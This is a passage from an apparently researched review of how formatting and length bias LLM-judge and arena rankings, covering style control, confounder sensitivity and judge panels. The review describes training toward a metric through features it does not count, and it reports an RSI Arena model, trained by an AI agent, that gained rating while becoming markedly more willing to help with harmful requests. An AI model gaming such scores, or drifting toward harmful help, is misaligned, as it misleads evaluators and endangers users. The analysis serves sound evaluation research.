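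Like other benchmarks with answer keys, SOS-Bench doesn't measure qualities such as tone and clarity, which DPO could improve without changing any SOS-Bench scores. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that honesty involves more than world knowledge. Their results therefore leave open whether the gains with the judge were only stylistic. But they show that a large gain can occur with little or no improvement in accuracy, so such a gain can't support a claim that the model has become more accurate.

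### How training amplifies a preference for bold text

Preference optimisation can also change formatting. Zhang and colleagues traced this from the preference data to the trained model.

Zhang and colleagues first compared human votes from Chatbot Arena with GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval. Both favoured longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here are". Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. The researchers describe GPT-4's preferences as typically stronger than people's. This was true of length, as GPT-4's preferred answers were 36% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 20% for people. But exclamation marks were a clearer mark of the preferred answer in the human votes. The prompts and models also differed between the two datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the judge.

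Their counterfactual pairs isolate the effect of a single format, but only for model judges. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with a link 87.25% and the one with a list 75.75%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on about 71,600 preference pairs, after removing the examples that contained the format they were studying. To some versions they added a few pairs in which the two answers were the same except for bold text or a list, and labelled the formatted one as better. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version in a separate test:

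| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

At 0.70%, about 500 pairs were enough to create a strong preference. These pairs were unusually effective because only formatting could explain the label. In ordinary preference data, a formatted answer usually differs in other ways too, so 500 ordinary pairs would probably have a smaller effect.

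Finally, they used the reward models to train Llama 3 8B. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers, and DPO trained it on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The trained models used more bold text and lists than the original, even when the reward model had received no added pairs. Methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers during training increased the formatting further. This is plausible because adding bold text is much easier for a model to learn than giving better advice.

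Formatting may not explain all of a trained model's success. Zhang and colleagues re-ranked eight models with a reward model adjusted to ignore bold text and lists. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with WPO, another preference optimisation method, fell from fourth to sixth. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from sixth to eighth, so the WPO version stayed two places ahead.

### Style control on Arena-Hard-Auto

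In late 2024, Arena-Hard-Auto adopted Chatbot Arena's style control. lmarena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* (2023), the benchmark's documentation, gives scores with and without the adjustment as of 14 November 2024:

| Model | Average length in tokens | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 691 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 869 | 84.9 | 71.0 |
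| Llama 3.1 70B | 628 | 55.7 | 51.8 |
| Athene 70B | 684 | 77.6 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 591 | 46.6 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 354 | 37.9 | 49.7 |

Two pairs of rows show how much of the gain from preference training remains after the adjustment. NVIDIA made Nemotron by training Llama 3.1 70B further with human preference data. The adjustment reduces Nemotron's lead over the original from about 1.50 to 0.82 in log-odds, or from 260 to 143 rating points, so 45% of the apparent gain is associated with length and markdown. Athene, which Nexusflow trained from Llama 3 70B, keeps more of its lead, which falls from about 239 points to 172. The conversions to rating points are rough because Arena-Hard gives strong preferences extra weight.

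In both cases, most of the gain remains after adjustment. Some of the remaining gain could reflect features the adjustment doesn't measure, such as tone, and some of the gain it removed could reflect real improvements in quality.

According to *JudgeArena* (2026), the second version of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, including a creative writing section, and includes style control. But EvalScope, a widely used evaluation toolkit, doesn't support style control in its version of the original benchmark, according to its *arena hard* documentation. A paper that reports an Arena-Hard score should therefore specify whether the score is style-controlled.

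### Evidence from newer judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the sarcasm and wrong-fact experiments with judges from 2026. The closest recent evidence is in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), which kept two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts fixed and changed the judge's instructions. The judge was GPT-4.1, released in 2025.

Telling GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first changed the score by only 0.49 points, which could be chance. The verdict changed on 26.9% of prompts, including changes to or from a tie. That was 6.7 points more than when Yorke reran the same instructions, but the changes largely cancelled out. If the usual instructions had made the judge neglect accuracy, and one model had been clearly more accurate, that model's score should have risen under the new instructions. But the two models may have been about equally accurate, and Yorke had no answer key to check which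 verdicts were right.

Yorke also tested whether the changed verdicts were related to the answers' length or markdown. None of the ten tests was significant after correction for multiple testing, but this does not rule out an effect of style.

With the default instructions, the score moved by about one point between reruns, and 21.2% of the individual results changed. On a leaderboard with 27 other models, the same answers placed 11th, 7th and 11th in three runs. A reported improvement of one point may therefore be noise.

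Even if a model judge agreed with people, that would not show that alignment training had improved more than the surface form of the answers. In the 2026 study of judge validity, a predictor that used only surface form reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

### How much formatting could explain a 60% win rate

Suppose a paper reports that a trained model beats its original version 60% of the time. In log-odds, that is:

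ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

On Compar:IA, the French government arena, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for other formatting. That is ln(1.19), or 0.174. The extra bold text needed to account for the whole result is:

0.405 / 0.174 = 2.3 standard deviations

If differences in bold text followed a bell curve, only about 1% of ordinary pairs would show a shift this large in the same direction. Bold text alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the training drastically changed the model's formatting. A shift of one standard deviation is more plausible, and removing its effect would lower the win rate from 60% to about 56%.

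But training rarely changes only one feature. In the same regression, the effect was 9.1% for headers and 6.6% for lists. Increasing all three features by one standard deviation would add 0.325 to the log-odds, or 80% of the reported gain. An increase of about 1.25 standard deviations in each would account for all of it.

These figures come from French voters, and a model judge may respond more strongly. Take GPT-4 Turbo's 89.5% preference for bold text in Zhang and colleagues' pairs, and imagine that training adds bold text to a share s of the answers and changes nothing else. If the judge is evenly split on the rest:

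0.895s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.60

The solution is s = 0.25, so adding bold text to a quarter of the answers would be enough. The real share would probably be larger, because answers usually differ in content too. Researchers still can't assume that human coefficients apply to their judge.

### What a paper should report

A reader can rule out a formatting explanation only if the paper includes enough information to check it. A paper that claims better alignment from a model judge's verdicts should report:

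- The average length and formatting of the answers before and after training, and how much both vary, so that readers can do the calculation above.
- The win rate with and without style control, along with coefficients estimated for the judge that the paper used.
- A comparison with the original model when a prompt tells it to write in the trained model's style. If the prompted model does equally well, the training may have achieved little that a system prompt could not.
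- A second set of verdicts on the same answers with the markdown removed.
- Results before and after training on tests with known answers for the specific quality claimed, such as accuracy or resistance to harmful requests, with confidence intervals.
- The judge's exact version, its instructions, the rule for ties and the results of an unchanged rerun.
- Results from at least one other judge, preferably from a family that did not label the training data.

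Using several judges and prompts also gives a more accurate margin of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) simulated evaluations on Chatbot Arena data with one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they didn't account for variation between judges and prompts.

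Human judges can help check whether a gain in tone or clarity is real. To judge accuracy, they need an answer key or enough time to check the facts, because training a model can make people more likely to approve its wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues found.

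## Which adjustments exist and how well they work

Public rankings mostly adjust for length and markdown, because a short program can count both. Arena made style control the default view on its leaderboard in May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Compar:IA and SEAL Showdown make similar adjustments. Specialised arenas use the same kind of regression. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models using clinicians' votes, adjusts for length, headers, lists, bold text and whether an answer contains citations.

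Arenas either randomise the order in which the two outputs appear or estimate its effect. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people play two versions of a browser game and vote for the better one, randomises which version comes first. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for data analysis, adds a position term to its regression.

| Variable | Can an evaluator randomise it? | Can a program count it? | Does a public ranking adjust for it? | What shows that adjusting helps? |
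|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes | Yes | Some do, others rely on random order | Random order removes the average advantage by design |
| Markdown | Yes, by showing some voters plain text | Yes | Arena, Compar:IA and SEAL Showdown | No clear gain in agreement with benchmarks |
| Loading time | Yes, by delaying answers | Yes | SEAL Showdown | Nothing published, but showing both answers together avoids the problem |
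| Tone and emojis | Emojis by deleting them, tone by rewriting | Emojis yes, tone only through a model's label | No, though LMArena published a test version | Nothing published |
| Vocabulary variety | Only by rewriting | Yes | Only a research version of Compar:IA's ranking | No clear gain in agreement with benchmarks |
| Citations | Yes, by hiding them | Their number yes, their accuracy no | Only in research analyses | Nothing published |
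| Confidence | Only by rewriting | Hedges yes, unjustified confidence no | No | Nothing published |
| Flattery | In separate tests, by changing the user's stated view | Some praise, but hardly any agreement | No | Nothing published, but separate tests measure it directly |
| Familiarity | Partly, by changing the judge | Only with the judge's word probabilities | No, though some evaluators use panels | Panels reduce self-preference but not biases that all members share |

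Only the first row has a remedy that is sure to work. For markdown, the available evidence mostly shows that the adjustment changes rankings, not that it improves them. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 between how heavily a model formats its answers and the change in its rating after adjustment. Models that format heavily lost points, as intended, but they would also have lost points if the coefficients had been twice as large as they should be.

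*Decentralized Arena* (2025), which ranks models using model judges, found that controlling for length, headers, lists and bold text together brought its ranking closest to Chatbot Arena's style-controlled one. But Chatbot Arena had controlled for the same four features, so the two rankings could agree more closely even if both adjustments had removed real quality. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, also found that controlling for length and markdown together worked better than controlling for either alone, and that length mattered more.

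### Whether presentation is part of quality

The best argument against adjustment is that people read whole answers, and layout affects how much they get out of them. There is good evidence for this from education. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply the material. Those studies tested teaching materials, not chatbot answers, but a reader comparing four phone contracts probably benefits from headings for similar reasons.

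A standard approach in economics is to count such features as part of the product. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, applied it to LMArena votes from 2024 and 2025. Caoui assumed that an answer's value to a user depends on the AI model's capabilities, measured mainly by benchmark scores, and on the answer's length, formatting, readability and tone. Caoui used the votes to estimate how much each of these matters to users, then calculated how much better off users were with the models available in July 2025 than with those of July 2024.

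The gain was 38% if users picked the best model for every prompt and 54% if they stayed with one company. To separate the effects of capabilities and presentation, Caoui gave the 2025 models the average presentation of the 2024 models and repeated the calculation. Presentation accounted for 39% to 42% of the gain and better capabilities for the rest. Presentation's share was largest for practical guidance (44% to 47%) and smallest for coding (29% to 32%). Based on a survey estimate of what chatbots were worth to Americans in 2024, the whole gain was worth $37 to $53 per user per month, including roughly $15 to $22 from presentation.

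These figures, from a preliminary draft, probably overstate the value of presentation. Caoui counts length as presentation but acknowledges that longer answers are often more complete. The calculation also uses votes to measure benefit, so if bold text wins votes without helping anyone, those votes still count as a gain for users. The calculation therefore can't settle whether presentation helps users.

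The best argument for adjustment is that people can prefer answers that do them no good. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers, and Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to apologise. Bold text is less harmful than either kind of answer, but a developer can easily add it to every answer and gain in an unadjusted ranking whether or not readers benefit.

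Adjusting for style can matter a great deal when comparing two models. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's assistant and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra had almost the same style-adjusted rating, 1,054 and 1,061. Huang and colleagues then arranged extra battles between the leading models. NVIDIA's assistant won 39 of its 65 battles against the Astra-trained one and lost 18. Some of these battles used web search, and the ratings exclude those. The battle results are more relevant to a company choosing an assistant for similar users, while the adjusted ratings are more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra taught its model to give equally good advice.

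Work on causal inference supports this division. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) summarises research in which the right control variables depend on what causes what and on which effect the analyst wants to estimate. Controlling for something that the treatment changes can bias the results of even a randomised experiment. In an arena, the treatment is the model that wrote the answer, and the choice of model affects formatting. An analyst who adjusts for formatting must therefore assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the formatting and the vote.

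### An example with three possible answers

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.2 in log-odds because its content is better. It also uses one standard deviation more bold text, which adds 0.174, the figure for Compar:IA when the regression includes only formatting. The two leads are:

Unadjusted: 400 × (0.2 + 0.174) / ln 10 = 65 points

Adjusted: 400 × 0.2 / ln 10 = 35 points

Now suppose that half of the formatting effect arises because bold text makes A's answers easier to use, while the other half only makes them look better. A fair score should keep the first half:

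Fair: 400 × (0.2 + 0.087) / ln 10 = 50 points

The unadjusted ranking overstates A's lead by 15 points, and the adjusted one understates it by 15. If r is the share of the formatting effect that reflects real help to the reader, the fair lead is 35 + 30r points. A wins about 59% of the votes whatever the value of r, so an analyst can't estimate r by collecting more votes and would have to measure something other than preference.

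Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both rankings, which gives readers the two ends of a range. The fair lead is between 35 and 65 points if the formatting coefficient is correct and r is between 0 and 1. It would fall below 35 if formatting harmed readers, for example by making a wrong answer look well researched.

### Where the coefficients can mislead

The formatting coefficient may be wrong because it comes from differences among each model's own answers. A model may use more bold text when it has several useful points to separate, so its answers with more bold text are partly preferred for their content. Suppose this accounts for 0.10 of the 0.174 coefficient. A rival trained by its developers to put bold phrases in every answer gains only the other 0.074, but the adjustment still deducts 0.174, which leaves the rival's rating 17 points too low.

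Using one average adjustment for every topic adds further errors. Across all topics on Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning. Deducting that average would leave a model that uses a lot of bold text 51 points too high on politics questions and 11 points too low on education questions, if Zilinskas and colleagues' separate estimates for those topics are right. The association between length and winning varied even more, with one standard deviation of extra length associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones.

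Strong models may also need a different coefficient from weak ones. Across all models on Compar:IA, lists were associated with winning, but among the highest-rated third or so of models, they were associated with 5.4% lower odds of winning. A shared coefficient may therefore lower top models' scores for lists that did not help them win. Leaving out interactions between formatting features does seem safe. Zilinskas and colleagues tested ten pairs of features, such as bold text and headings, and found no clear interaction after correcting for multiple tests.

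Differences between people may be larger still. Caoui found that tastes in formatting, readability and tone vary more from person to person than from prompt to prompt, while the reverse is true for capabilities. On average, people slightly preferred answers with emojis (coefficient 0.093), but the standard deviation across people was 1.176. If tastes follow a bell curve, as Caoui's model assumes, about 47% of people dislike emojis on a typical prompt. This would explain why emojis had almost no average effect in LMArena's regression. But the spread is hard to estimate because the dataset has only about 1.5 battles per user or session.

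An evaluator also can't assume that coefficients from one arena apply to another. Arena's 2024 coefficient for lists was 0.031. Huang and colleagues used the same four features and proportional differences, but their first-round estimate was 0.294, with an interval from 0.118 to 0.485. The lower bound is nearly four times Arena's figure.

### Training towards the adjusted score

Any score that developers try to raise tends to become a worse guide to what it was supposed to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews this problem in both benchmarks and training rewards. With style control, adding bold text everywhere should no longer raise a model's rank much, but developers can still try other strategies.

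A developer can switch to features that the regression doesn't count. Arena counts headers, lists and bold text but not tables, and Caoui's estimate for including a table is 0.207, or about 36 rating points for a person with average tastes. Moving the content of a list into a table could therefore gain votes and reduce the deduction. A developer can also use bold text mainly on subjects where it wins more votes than the adjustment deducts using its average coefficient. Training on recent votes could produce both patterns without anyone cheating or even knowing how the adjustment works.

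The second round of *RSI Arena*, after the AI agents had retrained their models using the votes, comes closest to a test. Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's assistant in the style-adjusted ratings. The one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained most, 172 points, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The adjustment should have removed the benefit of length itself, so the gain suggests that the longer answers were more useful, which is plausible because 61 tokens is only a few sentences. But the gain may also reflect a single length coefficient deducting too little when answers start out very short, as the Compar:IA figures suggest.

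A model can become less safe while its style-adjusted rating rises, which matters for claims about alignment. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points on NVIDIA's assistant after adjustment for style. Over the same period, its score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5, where lower is safer. Huang and colleagues had not mentioned safety in the task, and nothing shows that the votes caused the change.

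### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

A regression can't adjust for features that nobody recorded, and analysts may not know which way those features bias the results. Caoui found that people liked reasoning models less than other models with similar benchmark scores, and suggested that the longer wait for answers might be why. LMArena's data contain no response times, so Caoui couldn't test this. Scale AI did record loading times, and found that slower answers won more often.

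If an unmeasured feature adds 0.1 to the log-odds of winning per standard deviation, and model A has one standard deviation more of it than model B, A's lead over B is overstated by about 17 points. That is roughly two-thirds of the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

Researchers in other fields use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes two tools for this, the Cornfield inequality and the E-value. The E-value starts from a risk ratio, RR, which is the probability of an outcome with some feature divided by the probability without it:

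E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A hidden confounder could explain the whole association if its risk ratios with the feature and the outcome were both at least E, but not if both were below E.

In the full Compar:IA regression, the estimate for bold text is 11.0% higher odds of winning. Between equal models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, which gives a risk ratio of 1.052 and an E-value of about 1.29. Correctness could account for the whole association if, among otherwise similar answers, 65% of those with more bold text were correct against 50% of the others, and being correct raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. The second condition is easy to believe and the first is less likely, but one link can be weaker if the other is stronger. The same calculation gives E-values of about 1.37 for vocabulary variety on Compar:IA and 1.5 for length on Chatbot Arena.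 These figures are rough because the E-value suits features that are either present or absent, but it seems a moderately strong confounder could explain any of the three associations.

No arena appears to have published a sensitivity analysis of this kind. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of which features of online posts attract positive feedback, added simulated confounders of increasing strength to its regression until each effect stopped being significant. It measured strength by partial R², the share of the remaining variation that a variable explains. Except for the effect of toxicity, the tested effects stayed significant until the simulated confounder's partial R² exceeded 0.13, slightly above that of the strongest confounder the study had measured (0.12). An arena could run a similar test and report whether a hidden feature half as influential as length would change its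 top ten.

### Separating quality from shared bias in a panel of judges

Panels of model judges provide information that arena votes lack, because several judges score the same answer. Averaging their scores reduces the judges' independent errors but not the ones they share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to estimate and remove the shared errors without correct labels.

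In their model, each judge's score depends on the answer's true quality and on one or more other hidden influences that several judges share. They call these influences confounders, whether or not they are linked to which model wrote the answer. Some pairs of judges may also be directly related, perhaps because they were built from the same base model. For numerical scores, the method has three steps:

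1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. It records which judges still agree or disagree once all the other judges are taken into account.
2. Split this matrix into S − L. S is mostly zeros and holds the direct links between pairs of judges. L holds the broad patterns that a few hidden influences create across the whole panel.
3. Treat the strongest pattern in L as quality, and give more weight to judges that follow it closely.

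A second version, CARE-Tensor, suits either/or judgements. It divides the judges into three groups whose scores should be unrelated once quality and the shared influence are accounted for, then estimates both from the agreement among the groups.

Step 3 depends on the strong assumption that quality is what the judges share most. If every judge responds to headings more than to accuracy, the method will label the taste for headings as quality and give the most weight to the judges with the strongest taste for them. The proof for numerical scores also assumes that the hidden influences are independent of one another. This is false for length and quality if longer answers tend to be more complete, so the dispute about mediators applies here too. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings, which helps only if people don't share the bias.

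In tests on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models, one of the method's two versions did best on 11 of the datasets. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the numerical version was right 58.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% for averaging and 51.7% for a majority vote. The gain is small, and none of the three is much better than guessing. The choice of version also matters, and an evaluator without labels would not know which to trust. On one preference dataset, CARE-Tensor had the highest accuracy of nine methods (69.5%) and the numerical version had the lowest (54.3%).

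In a test closer to the problem of nuisance variables, Zhao and colleagues used answers that other researchers had altered, adding emojis or formatting to one version and a fake citation to another. On a ten-point scale, emojis and formatting moved the panel's combined score by 0.51 points with averaging and 0.38 with CARE. The fake citation moved it by 0.33 points with averaging and 0.23 with CARE. CARE therefore removed about a quarter of the change. It can't help with ordinary arena votes, since only one person judges each pair of answers.

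### Randomised trials with human voters

No arena appears to have published a randomised style trial like the one LMSYS promised. The closest experiment with people is Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison of rewritten answers, but their annotators judged answers to other people's questions, and the rewriting may have changed more than the style. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), 117 people gave 1,392 ratings to unlabelled texts from four models and stated how much they would pay. The study randomised the order of the texts and whether people were asked about personal use or beauty, but each text kept its own style, so the ratings can't separate style from content.

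A large arena could test markdown against plain text with a small share of its votes by varying the format of one model's answers and leaving its opponents' answers unchanged. If markdown raised the model's win rate from 50% to 54.3%, equivalent to the 0.174 in the example above, about 4,200 decisive votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is 3% of the votes in the Compar:IA study. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 17,000 decisive votes.

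The result would replace the disputed coefficient with a causal estimate for that model, but it would not show how much of the effect voters were right to reward. The arena could learn that by also timing how long people take to find a fact in each version. If formatting made them no faster, the case for removing its effect would be much stronger.
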